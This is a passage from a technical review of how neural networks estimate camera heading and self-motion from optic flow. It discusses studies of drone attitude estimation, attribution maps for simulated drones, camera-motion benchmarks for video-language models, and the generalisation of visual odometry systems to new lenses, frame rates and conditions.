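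Testing a trained network on frozen, shuffled or reversed frames can show that it ignores motion, but a change in its heading estimate does not prove that it uses motion. Shuffled frames contain jumps that no real camera makes, so even a network that relies on road edges might respond strangely to them.

Cropping the video to the road surface removes static cues such as the horizon and most long edges, and keeps some of the motion. But it also narrows the view, and in a narrow view a turn and a sideways movement produce similar flow. A higher error after cropping therefore does not prove that the network had relied on the horizon. Repainting every surface with a random pattern avoids this problem because it does not change the geometry of the flow. However, it leaves a static cue in place, because the outlines of the buildings still converge along the street.

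The cleanest test is to render the same camera movement in different scenes. Suppose the heading and the road can each be 0° or 10° to the right of the camera's axis. In ordinary footage the two always match, so a network that weights motion by 0.7 and the road by 0.3 gives the same correct estimates as a network that uses only motion. But if the heading is 10° and the road is at 0°, the first network estimates 7°, the motion-only network 10°, and a network that uses only the road 0°.

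### A drone that estimates its tilt

Hagenaars, Stroobants and colleagues (2025), in *All Eyes, no IMU*, ran a cropping experiment on a network that helps fly a drone. The network estimates the drone's rotation rate and its attitude, which is its roll and pitch relative to gravity. It does not estimate heading, and attitude does not determine heading. For example, a drone that tilts to the right accelerates to the right but may still be drifting left. The experiment is therefore relevant to heading only by analogy, in that the horizon in a still picture can reveal attitude much as road edges can reveal heading.

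Drones normally get these values from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. Hagenaars and colleagues replaced it with a downward-facing event camera behind a 140° lens. Each pixel of this camera signals changes in brightness instead of the camera recording whole pictures. Software combined each 5 ms of signals into a 320 × 240 pixel frame, with separate counts for brightening and darkening. The network has about 425,000 weights. Its convolutional layers compress each frame, a memory block combines the result with earlier frames, and further layers produce the angles and rates. The network was trained to match the flight controller's IMU-based estimates, using flights in a single indoor arena.

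With the network in control, the drone hovered for about ten minutes, using a separate flow sensor for the velocity it needed to hold its position. After the experimenters subtracted constant biases, most errors were within 3° for angle and 18°/s for rotation rate. The network tended to underestimate large angles and fast rotations, which Hagenaars and colleagues attribute partly to its slow memory and partly to biases in the training flights.

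They also compared several versions of the network on new recordings from the same arena. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

| Network | Attitude | Rotation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only, with memory | 1.51° | 10.65°/s |
| Camera and motor speeds, with memory | 1.64° | 9.57°/s |
| Camera and gyroscope, with memory | 1.47° | 4.01°/s |
| Camera only, no memory | 2.17° | 18.65°/s |
| Camera only, spiking units with memory | 2.17° | 15.03°/s |

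Removing the network's memory raised the rotation error by 75% but the attitude error by only 44%. Hagenaars and colleagues explain that a single image can reveal attitude through horizon-like lines near the edges of the view. The version without memory still receives some motion information, though, because each frame contains 5 ms of motion, and an event camera sends almost nothing when it is still and the scene doesn't change.

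Motion can reveal attitude too, because tilt makes a drone accelerate. For roll $\phi$, sideways speed $v_y$, height $z$, roll rate $p$ and gravity $g$, the flow straight below the drone and the change in speed are

$$\omega_y = -\frac{\cos^2(\phi)\,v_y}{z} + p, \qquad \dot{v}_y = g\tan\phi$$

If a drone hovering 2 m above the ground tilts by 5° and holds that tilt, it accelerates at 0.86 m/s². After half a second it moves at 0.43 m/s, and the flow below it is 0.21 rad/s. A level drone already drifting at that speed would produce almost the same flow, so the network needs the change in flow over time to distinguish the two. That change also depends on height, and a 10° tilt at 4 m makes the flow grow at nearly the same rate as a 5° tilt at 2 m. A network that had learned the relation between tilt and flow growth only at the usual heights of one arena would be relying on motion but still using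 a shortcut. It could avoid the shortcut by also using the roll rate, which measures how quickly the tilt is changing.

To make the network rely more on motion, the experimenters trained a copy on only the middle 160 × 120 pixels of the image, which removed most of the horizon-like lines. They tested both networks on new recordings from the arena, an office and an outdoor area, and on a public recording of a camera rotating in front of a flat poster. They plotted the errors but didn't print the values. The full-view network estimated attitude more accurately in the arena, the office and outdoors. The cropped network had lower errors for both attitude and rotation on the poster recording, which has no line to show which way is up. Relative to its error in the arena, the cropped network's error also grew less in new places than the full-view network's did. A cropped network without memory estimated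 both attitude and rotation poorly.

The relative comparison favours a network that starts with a larger error. If one network's error rose from 1.5° to 4.5° and another's from 3° to 6°, both would rise by 3°, but the first would triple while the second only doubled. In the office and outdoors, the full view was still the better choice.

On the poster recording, the cropped network outperformed the full-view network, which is better evidence that it had learned to use motion. But the recording came from a different camera, and the change of lens may have hurt the full-view network more. The camera also only rotated, so its tilt produced no acceleration, and the cropped network could not have used the relation between tilt and acceleration to estimate attitude here. It more likely added up the rotation over time.

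Hagenaars and colleagues note that a wide view helps to separate rotational from translational flow. The crop removed that benefit along with the horizon, so the full view's advantage elsewhere doesn't have to come from the horizon. Flying the full-view network over textured ground without straight lines would show how much each contributed.

### Which parts of the flow drive a simulated bee

An experimenter can also estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a particular output, instead of removing a cue. Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* for four simulated drones that received optic flow and no images. Honeybees, which inspired the design, rely heavily on flow when they fly through clutter. Each drone controlled its forward and sideways acceleration and learned by trial and error to fly through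 six tunnels with cylindrical obstacles. It received a reward for getting further along the tunnel and a penalty for crashing.

The simulator used the drone's true velocity and its distance from each surface to compute the flow across a 120° view. It set the rotation to zero because the rotational flow was often much larger than the translational flow, so the drone never had to separate the two.

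The attribution method, SHAP, is based on Shapley values, which divide the result of a game among its players. The players here are the $n$ regions of the flow field. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over all the sets of other regions, and $v(S)$ is the agent's output when only the regions in $S$ keep their real values and the rest take typical ones. The value is thus the average change in output when region $i$ gets its real flow. Rajbhandari and colleagues took the absolute size of these values, smoothed them across the image and averaged them over the four agents.

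The largest values were at the nearest edges of obstacles, where the flow changes abruptly. The next largest were in regions of fast flow, such as the middle of a near obstacle and the closest parts of the walls. All four agents showed this pattern, and all stayed near the middle of the free space, as honeybees do. Rajbhandari and colleagues suggest that the agents steer away from fast flow and give extra weight to abrupt changes in flow.

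High values in regions of fast flow do not show that an agent responds specifically to fast flow. Even if an agent added up the flow with equal weights, a near wall would get a high value, because each region's value would be proportional to the difference between its flow and the typical flow. High values at an obstacle's edges are better evidence of what the agent relies on, because an equally weighted sum would give the obstacle's whole face similar values.

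Even a large Shapley value does not mean that the agent needs the region. Suppose an agent brakes if the flow is fast in region A or region B, and the flow is fast in both. Adding A first changes the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after B changes nothing. Averaging the two gives A a value of 0.5, and B gets the same. But if the flow slowed in only one region, the agent would still brake. Taking absolute values also removes their sign, so the map does not show whether an edge pushes the drone left or right.

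Near and far surfaces meet at edges, so parallax is strongest there, and a heading network that used parallax might produce a similar map. But these agents output acceleration and could be detecting obstacles rather than estimating heading. Smoothing the flow across an edge while leaving the obstacle's average flow unchanged would test whether the agents depend on the discontinuity in flow.

### Camera direction in video-language models

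Video-language models answer written questions about video, and several recent benchmarks test whether they can tell how the camera moved. *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these, CameraBench, for which trained annotators labelled about 3,000 internet videos. The benchmark scores six directions of translation separately from six directions of rotation, so it comes closer to measuring heading than a single score for camera motion would. But the directions are categories such as "forward" or "left", not angles.

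The score is average precision, which measures how well a model ranks clips that contain a movement above those that do not. Random guessing scores about the percentage of clips that contain the movement. Some scores in the table are averages of the published ones. COLMAP is a classical geometric method that matches features between frames and solves for the camera's positions. MegaSAM works similarly but with learned components, and DUSt3R is a network that reconstructs scenes from pairs of images. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are general video-language models, now more than a year old.

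| | Forward | Backward | Left and right | Up and down | All rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| COLMAP | 36 | 13 | 32 | 16 | 38 |
| DUSt3R | 59 | 24 | 33 | 24 | 50 |
| MegaSAM | 74 | 44 | 45 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63 | 14 | 28 | 21 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 83 | 49 | 58 | 38 | 63 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 11 points behind MegaSAM on forward movement and 30 points behind on backward movement, where it barely beat guessing. A model that had learned to associate certain kinds of scene with forward camera movement would show this pattern. But backward shots are also harder in other ways. In many of them, the camera retreats in front of a walking person, who stays the same size in the picture. Lin and colleagues show one such clip with a plain background, in which MegaSAM finds no translation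 and COLMAP crashes. The look of the scene helps here, because a viewer who knows that people usually walk forward can work out that the camera is retreating.

Fine-tuning on about 1,400 other labelled videos raised the model above MegaSAM for every direction of translation, while MegaSAM stayed ahead for five of the six rotations. The gain could come from better use of motion, but the model could also have learned which scenes tend to go with which movement, or how the annotators apply the labels.

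The fine-tuned model's answers to a separate set of yes/no questions give some reason to doubt that it learned parallax. People without training often confuse a zoom with forward movement, and Lin and colleagues attribute such errors to a limited understanding of parallax. A zoom at rate $k$ moves every point at $\dot{x} = kx$, while forward movement gives $\dot{x} = xT_z/Z$, which depends on the point's depth $Z$. The two are identical when the camera directly faces a flat wall and differ only when the scene has depth. The model answered 59.2% of the questions about easily confused motions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This was its lowest score on the nine groups of questions. The next lowest was 69.5%, for the direction of motion, and its overall accuracy was 78.5%.

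Lin and colleagues pair each question with two videos that have opposite answers, so a model cannot succeed from the wording alone. But the two videos show different scenes, so the look of each scene can still help a model answer. For questions about direction, pairing each clip with the same clip played in reverse would remove that help, apart from giveaways such as people walking backwards.

Later work still reports difficulty with camera motion. *CaMo* (2026) notes that video-captioning models can describe coarse camera movements but typically miss finer patterns such as arcs. *When Left Is Right?* (2026) adds modules for camera pose and flow to a newer model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B. Without these modules, the model scored 67.2 on 1,000 yes/no questions from CameraBench, but this score pools different kinds of camera motion and doesn't measure translation separately. *CamChoreo* (2026), a benchmark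 of how camera motion changes over time, warns that cinematic labels reflect production conventions and can be ambiguous. A network's answer can therefore differ from the label even when the network has judged the movement correctly.

### Geometry inside multi-view transformers

Multi-view transformers such as DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 take two or more images and output the position of each camera and the depth of the scene. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues tested whether these networks use geometry or expectations learned from their training images (*On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, 2025).

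Their test relies on a rule for matching points in two images. Let $R$ be the rotation between the cameras and $\mathbf{t}$ the translation, and let $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_2$ be the image positions of the same stationary point. Then

$$\mathbf{x}_2^{\mathsf T} E\,\mathbf{x}_1 = 0, \qquad E = [\mathbf{t}]_\times R$$

where $[\mathbf{t}]_\times$ is the matrix that forms a cross product with $\mathbf{t}$. For a given point in the first image, the rule restricts its match in the second to a line. All these lines cross at one point, the epipole, which is the counterpart of the focus of expansion (FOE) for two separate images.

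Bratulić and colleagues trained small probes to recover the fundamental matrix, a version of $E$ that includes the lens settings. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probes began to succeed around layers 12 to 14. From about layer 10, some of VGGT's attention heads, which compare patches across images, already matched patches that showed the same point. DUSt3R showed both abilities earlier in its decoder.

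A probe can find information that a network doesn't use to produce its output, so Bratulić and colleagues also switched off attention in the matching heads and measured the effect on the predicted camera positions. Disabling four heads in one layer of VGGT substantially degraded the predictions, while disabling heads in random early or late layers had little effect. This is good evidence that the output depends on those heads, though the researchers acknowledge that the heads may do more than matching. When they removed only the exact matches between patches, the networks could still recover part of the geometry from neighbouring patches.

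Other tests suggest that VGGT relies on learned expectations. When white squares covered parts of one image, about half of the attention heads that had matched the hidden points still did so. VGGT's error barely rose, while a classical algorithm became clearly worse with either hand-designed or learned feature matches. VGGT might have inferred the hidden points from similar objects in its training data, but it might also have used the visible parts around them. In scenes with identical objects arranged in a circle, VGGT used shadows to tell them apart and did better than the classical methods. Without the shadows, every method failed. VGGT also failed more often when the lighting changed strongly in only one of the two images.

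The look of the scene thus helps VGGT find matches, which then constrain the camera's movement. The estimate still depends on how points have shifted, unlike a heading estimated directly from a road's direction. VGGT did not always beat classical geometric methods. For cameras placed close together side by side, those methods had a lower median error when they succeeded, though they failed more often.

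These results do not test translation direction separately from rotation. The researchers measured the Sampson error, which is roughly the distance in pixels between matched points and the lines they should lie on. This error can be small even when the heading is badly wrong. For example, with the earlier wall at 4 m, the image motion predicted for a heading of 10° with a yaw of 0.05 rad/s is close to that for pure translation towards 20.6°, differing by less than 0.3 pixels anywhere in the picture for two images taken a tenth of a second apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a view 23° wide. Bratulić and colleagues describe errors below 1 or 2 pixels as typical of a well-calibrated system. Their image pairs are less ambiguous than this example, because many of the cameras are far apart and the objects have depth, but consecutive video frames are often close to the worst case.

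*RegimeVGGT* (2026) probes VGGT for camera pose, depth, surface orientation and the positions of scene points. As a useful control, it subtracts what simple two-dimensional image features can already predict, but its plot of the controlled results leaves out pose. *StereoVGGT* (2026) suggests that VGGT's learned expectations may conflict with the precise matching that stereo vision requires. Showing a network the same frame twice would test such expectations more directly, because any consistent translation in the output would have to come from something other than motion between the frames.

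CameraBench, these analyses and the drone experiment do not isolate heading, because none of them measures the angle between the estimated and true directions of translation. Depth Anything 3, a multi-view transformer, already outputs the camera positions needed for this measurement. In *Motion Focus Recognition in Fast-Moving Egocentric Video*, Hong, Tribble and colleagues (2026) use these positions to project a direction of movement onto the image, but they compute it from acceleration instead of velocity. When a person walks in a straight line at a steady speed, the acceleration is zero and the projected point is undefined, although the heading is clear. They also judged the results only by eye, on 30 clips. Projecting the velocity $(v_x, v_y, v_z)$ would give the heading at $x = f\,v_x/v_z$, and rendering the same camera path in several scenes would show how much that point depends on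 appearance.

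## Which cues keep working when conditions change?

A network in use encounters streets, lenses and movements that were not in its training data, a difference called a distribution shift. Whether its heading estimate stays accurate depends on the cue it learned, and the flow equation predicts which shifts make each cue unreliable. Most of the tests come from visual odometry, the estimation of a camera's motion from its images, because engineers often train such a system on one dataset and run it on another.

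### Predictions from the flow equation

The table describes a hypothetical network that learned a single cue from forward driving with one camera. Each row changes one condition, and "works" means the cue still gives the heading relative to the camera. The camera rotates only in the third row.

| Change | Most common heading | Road edges | Global averages | Uncorrected still point | Parallax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
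| New scenery, same depths | Works | Fails without a road | Works | Works | Works |
| One side of the scene nearer | Works | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| More rotation | Works | Works on a straight road | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Moving object | Works | Works if visible | Fails | Fails if covered | Works if the background dominates |
| Sparse or blurred texture | Works | Often works | Noisier | Noisier | Fails early |
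| Longer lens, focal length unknown | Works | Wrong angle | Wrong angle | Wrong angle | Wrong angle |
| Camera turned on its mount | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Sideways travel | Fails | Fails | Divides by zero | Outside the view | Lines become parallel |
| Backward travel | Fails | Fails | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |

The most common heading works as a cue in so many rows only because the changes in those rows don't affect the heading. Road edges still work under rotation because a still frame contains no rotational flow. If the camera shakes on a straight road, the point where the edges meet moves across the image with the heading.

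Turning the camera 5° to the left of the car's direction puts the heading 5° to the right of the camera's axis when the car drives straight. The FOE moves there too, so a network that uses it is still correct, while one that always outputs "straight ahead" is 5° off. Raising the camera from 1.5 to 2 m reduces the ground's translational flow by a quarter at every image position, because the depth of the ground there grows with the camera's height. The heading does not change, but a network that infers distance travelled from the ground's flow will underestimate that distance by 25%. Wang, Hu and Scherer warn of this error in *TartanVO* (2020) for networks trained on KITTI, a set of recordings from one car.

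If an observer who was heading 10° to the right backs away along the same line, the flow arrows converge on the old FOE and the parallax lines still cross there. Both global averages change sign, so their ratio stays the same. A network that uses only the position of the FOE, or only this ratio, will still output 10° right, the opposite of the true direction. It also needs the sign of the expansion, but training on forward driving doesn't require it to learn this. In sideways travel, the FOE lies outside a 90° field of view once the heading passes 45°. Driving datasets contain little backward or sideways movement, so good scores on them are no evidence about the last two rows.

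### Learning motion directly from images

Odometry researchers rarely report heading error. The usual KITTI scores are drift in position, as a percentage of the distance travelled, and drift in rotation, in degrees per 100 m, both averaged over stretches of 100 to 800 m. A position drift of 5.2% can come from either a steady heading error of 3° or a 5.2% error in distance. A rotation error that builds up evenly to 3° over 100 m causes a position drift of 2.6% by the end of that stretch.

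Headings on KITTI also vary little relative to the camera. The rear axle of a car that does not skid moves straight ahead. A camera 1.5 m in front of the axle also moves sideways in a turn, but when the car travels at 10 m/s and turns at 10°/s, the camera's heading is only 1.5° from straight ahead. A network could therefore do well on these recordings by estimating speed and rotation and ignoring heading.

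Early networks often failed even on new streets filmed by the same car. *DeepVO* (Mohanty, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) trained a convolutional network on seven KITTI sequences to estimate a car's movement from pairs of frames, then tested it on four sequences from different surroundings. The training error fell quickly, but the test error barely changed. When the frame pairs from all eleven sequences were instead split at random into training and test sets, both errors fell.

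Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the network treats the problem as specific to a scene. The random split makes this easy because it puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. With half the pairs in training, 75% of the test pairs have an immediate neighbour there, recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later, and this rises to 96% with 80% in training. A network could succeed by matching each picture to an almost identical training picture and repeating its answer. *LS-VO* (2017) suggests a more general reason for poor transfer. Most learned methods train feature extraction and motion estimation together, which ties the motion estimate to the appearance and depth of the training scenes.

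A later system, also called DeepVO, added recurrent layers and did much better on held-out KITTI sequences. In a small study first written in 2023, *End-to-End Visual Odometry with RNNs and Attention*, Li, Liu and Yu (2026) retrained it on 13 handheld recordings. Its position error was 0.23 m on the training recordings and 2.80 m on four others. The best of their own designs, a transformer with access to the whole recording, had an error of 2.24 m on those four. They did not compare these errors with those of a constant guess, which might not be much worse in a room. With so few recordings, the result mainly illustrates that a network can fit its training paths without learning to estimate motion.

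### Flow first, then motion

TartanVO uses one network to compute optic flow from two frames and a second to estimate translation and rotation from that flow. Wang and colleagues trained it on more than 400,000 simulated frames of indoor, urban, natural and science-fiction scenes, with a camera that moved and turned at random. The training loss scales the estimated and true translations to length 1 before comparing them, so it penalises errors in heading but not in distance.

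TartanVO was not trained on KITTI. On the three KITTI sequences for which both systems have scores, its average drift was 5.3% in position and 3.0° per 100 m in rotation, against 5.8% and 6.4° for the recurrent DeepVO, which was trained on other KITTI sequences. TartanVO had an advantage in position because it received its scale from the true path. Rotation scores do not depend on scale, and TartanVO's rotation drift was less than half of DeepVO's.

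Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to varied data. They trained the motion network alone on 20,000, 100,000 and 400,000 frames of true flow, and the gap between its error on the training scenes and its error in three unseen environments shrank with each increase. Because this network learned from exact flow vectors, it could not have learned what its training scenes looked like. The remaining gap more likely arose because the network had adapted to the depths and camera movements in those scenes, much as Layton, Peng and Steinmetz's networks did worse in a cloud of dots than in front of walls. However, the experiment varied the number of frames, so it doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity. The researchers also didn't train a network on the same data without the flow step, so it is unknown how much that step helped.

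### A new lens

Even a network that locates the FOE perfectly will report the wrong heading if it assumes the wrong focal length. The heading angle is

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{x_F}{f}$$

so an FOE at $x = 0.176$ means 10° for $f = 1$ and 5.0° for $f = 2$. Now let the observer head 10° to the right with the longer lens. The FOE appears at $x = 0.353$, and a network that learned with $f = 1$ reports 19.4°. The global averages and the meeting point of the road edges lead to the same wrong angle. Only a heading of exactly 0° is safe, because its FOE stays in the centre of the image.

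When the camera also rotates, the longer lens affects some methods more than others. The parallax lines still cross at $x = 0.353$ because the method cancels rotation without using the focal length, so the error stays at 9.4°. The error is larger for a rule that estimates yaw from the curvature of a wall's flow. With the wall at 4 m and a yaw of 0.05 rad/s, the longer lens halves the curvature, so the rule infers a yaw of only 0.025 rad/s. It then subtracts a uniform leftward flow of 0.025, although the yaw actually produced 0.1. The rule treats the remaining flow as sideways movement and reports a heading of 33.1°.

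TartanVO avoids this by taking the camera's parameters as two extra input images. These give each pixel's horizontal and vertical distance from the optical centre divided by the focal length, which is the tangent of the viewing angle. A 10° heading puts the FOE 56 pixels from the centre when the focal length is 320 pixels and 113 pixels away when it is 640, but the extra image contains 0.176 at both places. Wang and colleagues imitated new lenses by randomly cropping and enlarging the training images, and tested the motion network with and without the extra input.

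| Training | Test error, original lens | Test error, varied lenses |
|---|---|---|
| One lens, no camera parameters | 0.074 | unusable |
| One lens, with camera parameters | 0.071 | unusable |
| Varied lenses, no camera parameters | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Varied lenses, with camera parameters | 0.055 | 0.072 |

Training on varied data made the network less accurate on the original lens unless it also received the parameters. This follows from the equation because, without the parameters, one FOE position has several correct headings, and the best the network can do is compromise between them.

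The first two rows are consistent with a network that uses the geometric algorithm, which requires the focal length. With a single lens, the extra images are the same for every example, so a network can store the focal length in its weights. A geometric rule with $f = 1$ built in would pass the same test and fail with the same new lenses. The results therefore don't support Wang and colleagues' inference that the network had learned a very different algorithm.

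Real systems also become much less accurate when they assume the wrong lens. *Monocular Visual Odometry without Calibration or Test-time Optimization* (Yugay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares a network called CalfVO with DPVO, in which a recurrent network tracks small image patches and a geometric solver finds the camera motion that fits the tracks. The table gives the average error per frame on two datasets that neither system was trained on.

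| | TUM (mostly handheld) | EuRoC (drone) |
|---|---|---|
| DPVO with true camera parameters | 6.7 mm, 0.39° | 2.7 mm, 0.04° |
| DPVO with estimated parameters | 9.7 mm, 0.49° | 32.2 mm, 0.82° |
| CalfVO, no parameters supplied | 5.2 mm, 0.34° | 20.7 mm, 0.31° |

DPVO's position error on EuRoC grew 12-fold and its rotation error 21-fold when an estimate from the first frame replaced the true lens parameters. CalfVO doesn't take these parameters as input because it estimates motion directly from images, and it beat DPVO on both datasets when they were unknown. When they were known, DPVO was far better on EuRoC. DPVO's scale and overall rotation were also fitted to the true path, while CalfVO's were not.

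CalfVO must somehow account for the lens's focal length, perhaps from the scene's appearance or from the flow produced when the camera turns. Its training sets include both the longest and the shortest focal lengths among the five benchmarks, relative to image width, so it was not tested on a lens outside its training range. A small error per frame also does not guarantee an accurate heading. If a handheld camera moves at 0.3 m/s and records 30 frames per second, it travels 10 mm between frames, and a sideways error of 5.2 mm puts the heading off by 27°.

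### Depth from a single image

Two recent driving systems combine flow with estimates from the appearance of single frames. *ZeroVO* (Lai, Yin and Ohn-Bar, 2025) adds depth, camera parameters and a written description of the scene, each from an existing network. *OpenVO* (Nguyen, Nhu and Lin, 2026) adds depth, camera parameters and the frame rate, but no text. Both teams trained their systems on one Singapore district from the nuScenes driving dataset and tested them without retraining on the dataset's other districts, on KITTI, and on Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities.

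The scores below are position and rotation drift per 100 m. TartanVO and DPVO got their scale from the true path. DROID-SLAM, a learned matching system with a geometric solver, got its scale from a separate network's depth estimates.

| | KITTI | nuScenes, new districts | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TartanVO | 13.9%, 3.3° | 10.3%, 6.4° | 11.2%, 5.3° |
| DPVO | 8.3%, 2.4° | 4.3%, 2.9° | 2.7%, 1.3° |
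| DROID-SLAM with estimated depth | 14.2%, 2.7° | 17.1%, 1.5° | 16.7%, 1.8° |
| ZeroVO, flow only | 18.8%, 5.5° | 19.4%, 7.4° | 12.2%, 6.3° |
| ZeroVO, flow and depth | 9.0%, 2.9° | 12.3%, 5.2° | 8.6%, 4.1° |
| ZeroVO, flow, depth and text | 7.7%, 2.7° | 11.0%, 4.5° | 6.8%, 3.1° |
| OpenVO | 9.0%, 3.4° | 9.0%, 3.9° | 3.3%, 2.8° |

Flow alone transferred worst. Adding depth halved the position drift on KITTI, partly because depth supplies the scale that flow lacks. But rotation drift fell almost as much, which scale cannot explain. Once the depth $Z$ is known at every point, the flow equation is linear in the six components of self-motion, and three well-placed points are enough to solve it. A network with good depth estimates can then separate rotation from translation without finding near and far points side by side, though depth helps it little in front of a bare wall.

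This ablation does not completely isolate the effect of depth, because Lai and colleagues feed in the depth map together with the estimated camera parameters. They point out that KITTI's camera differs strongly from the others, so some of the gain on KITTI could come from the camera parameters. Either way, an estimate based on appearance made a motion-based system transfer better. The depth network was trained on many datasets, which covered a much wider range of scenes than one district of Singapore.

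Changing the frame rate exposes another learned expectation, the distance a car usually travels between frames. Nguyen and colleagues took the flow-and-depth version of ZeroVO, trained on footage at 12 frames per second, and tested it on Argoverse 2 at different rates. Its position drift rose from 8.6% at 10 frames per second to 61.6% at 20, while OpenVO's rose from 3.3% to 9.8%. At 20 frames per second, a car travels 60% as far between frames as it does at 12, so a network that always output the usual distance would overshoot by 67%, close to the observed drift. ZeroVO's rotation drift also rose, from 4.1° to 27.4°, so the network may have relied on the usual turn between frames as well. The direction of translation should be easier to preserve, because halving the interval roughly halves the length of every flow arrow and leaves the FOE in place, but neither drift score shows whether the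 network preserved it.

### When the flow is poor

Even with correct geometry, a system estimates motion poorly if it measures the flow badly. The classical system ORB-SLAM matches corner-like features and solves for the camera's motion from their positions. It lost track in nine of 16 difficult simulated recordings with fog, rain, moving objects and fast movement, while TartanVO produced a path for all 16. TartanVO also beat the four geometric systems in the comparison on two EuRoC drone recordings with very fast rotation. On the easier recordings, the best geometric system was usually several times more accurate than TartanVO.

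Fast rotation is hard to handle in practice, although parallax cancels it in theory. If a camera with a focal length of 320 pixels turns at 100°/s and records 30 frames per second, rotation shifts the image centre by 18.6 pixels between frames. If the shutter stays open for half that time, rotation also smears each feature over 9.3 pixels. The heading estimate depends on the much smaller shifts that translation causes. At a forward speed of 1 m/s and a heading of 10°, translation shifts a point at a depth of 4 m and $x = 0.4$ horizontally by just 0.6 pixels.

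Darkness and rain have a similar effect. Lai and colleagues compared overall path errors on nuScenes by day, at night, in rain and in strong glare. For ZeroVO with extra training on web videos, the errors in the three difficult conditions were 2.8 to 3.1 times the daytime error. For DROID-SLAM with estimated depth the range was almost the same. ZeroVO was more accurate throughout, but it lost proportionally as much when the images got worse. (The routes and speeds may also have differed between conditions.)

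Static cues can help at low speed. In the earlier parallax example, a measurement error of 0.003 rad/s tilted one of the lines by 3° at a speed of 1 m/s. At 0.1 m/s the difference vector is ten times shorter, and the same error tilts the line by 28°. Road edges are just as visible at either speed. Suppose they indicate the heading with a standard deviation of 2°. Under the weighting rule that Niehorster and colleagues fitted to people, the edges should get a weight of 0.2 when the motion estimate has a standard deviation of 1°, and 0.96 when it has one of 10°. In the second case, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of just under 2°. Relying on the road at low speed is therefore not necessarily a mistake for a network, though it will cause errors if the car slides sideways or the road bends.

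### What the remedies cost

Using optic flow as the input keeps the appearance of the training scenes out of the motion network, but it also discards information about depth and the lens. ZeroVO's flow-only version had neither. The flow network's own training also matters. Li, Liu and Yu found that a version of DeepVO using frozen features from FlowNet, which was trained on images of chairs, did worse on their held-out handheld videos than one that learned its features from scratch.

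More varied training data helps most when the network also receives the quantity that varies. TartanVO needed the camera parameters, and OpenVO needed the frame rate. When Nguyen and colleagues trained OpenVO at three frame rates but removed that input, its overall path error on KITTI was 152 m, compared with 93 m for the full system. They suspect that mixing frame rates also makes training less consistent and slightly raises the error over short stretches. Adding unfiltered data can make a network less accurate. When Lai and colleagues trained ZeroVO on web videos labelled with its own estimates, its position drift on KITTI rose from 7.7% to 9.1%. It fell to 6.8% only after they filtered out unreliable and repetitive examples.

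Recurrence improved the flow-trained networks' agreement with people, but it has not ensured transfer in odometry. The recurrent DeepVO had twice TartanVO's rotation drift on KITTI, although TartanVO uses only two frames. Recurrent memory can average out noise but can also store how a car usually speeds up and turns.

Masking moving objects removes their false motion and leaves a hole in the flow. Methods that use the FOE or parallax can work with what remains. The global averages cannot, at least not directly: with the right quarter of the view blank, they turned a heading of 10° into 23.1°. The remedy is to average over the visible part only and to correct for its mean horizontal position $\bar{x}$:

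$$\tan(\text{heading}) = \frac{1}{f}\left(\bar{x} - \frac{2\,\overline{\dot{x}}}{D}\right)$$

For the blank quarter $\bar{x}$ is −0.25, and the formula again gives 10°. A network would have to learn this correction from examples with masks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Approaches, Challenges, and Applications for Deep Visual Odometry*, call reducing the influence of moving objects effective but challenging. Masking every car also removes the parked ones, whose edges supply useful parallax. CalfVO has no such mask and learned mostly from stationary scenes, and Yugay and colleagues expect it to perform worse among moving objects.

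A network can also be trained separately for each new camera, as *Towards Visual Ego-motion Learning in Robots* (Pillai and Leonard, 2017) proposes for ordinary, fisheye and mirror-based cameras. The labels come from the robot's satellite positioning and wheel sensors. The network makes a separate estimate from each tracked point, then combines them, so like the matrix model of MSTd, it cannot use parallax. The method can work on a car, whose wheels tie its direction of travel to its turning, but it is risky on a drone, which can slide sideways while it turns.

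Systems that follow a learned front end with a geometric solver give the best rotation estimates in the driving table. DROID-SLAM had the lowest rotation drift on nuScenes, and DPVO had the lowest on the other two datasets. These systems depend on the lens, as DPVO's results on EuRoC show, and need another source of scale. *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual–Inertial Estimation?* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested the reverse arrangement by adding a network's motion estimate to a solver that already combined a camera with inertial sensors, keeping everything else the same. Across four recordings, the average path error changed by 0.2%, and giving that estimate five times the weight increased the error by 8.2%. The study tested only one network, so a better one might still help.

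Zhang and Lu also let the solver adjust its estimate of the camera's mounting relative to the inertial sensors while it ran, starting from the correct value. The average path error rose by 46% without the network's estimate and by 52% with it, while the error over short intervals changed by less than 2%. Adjusting the mounting estimate helps when the camera has really moved relative to the sensors, but the solver can also change it to compensate for other errors, and a test of short movements would not reveal the resulting increase in path error.
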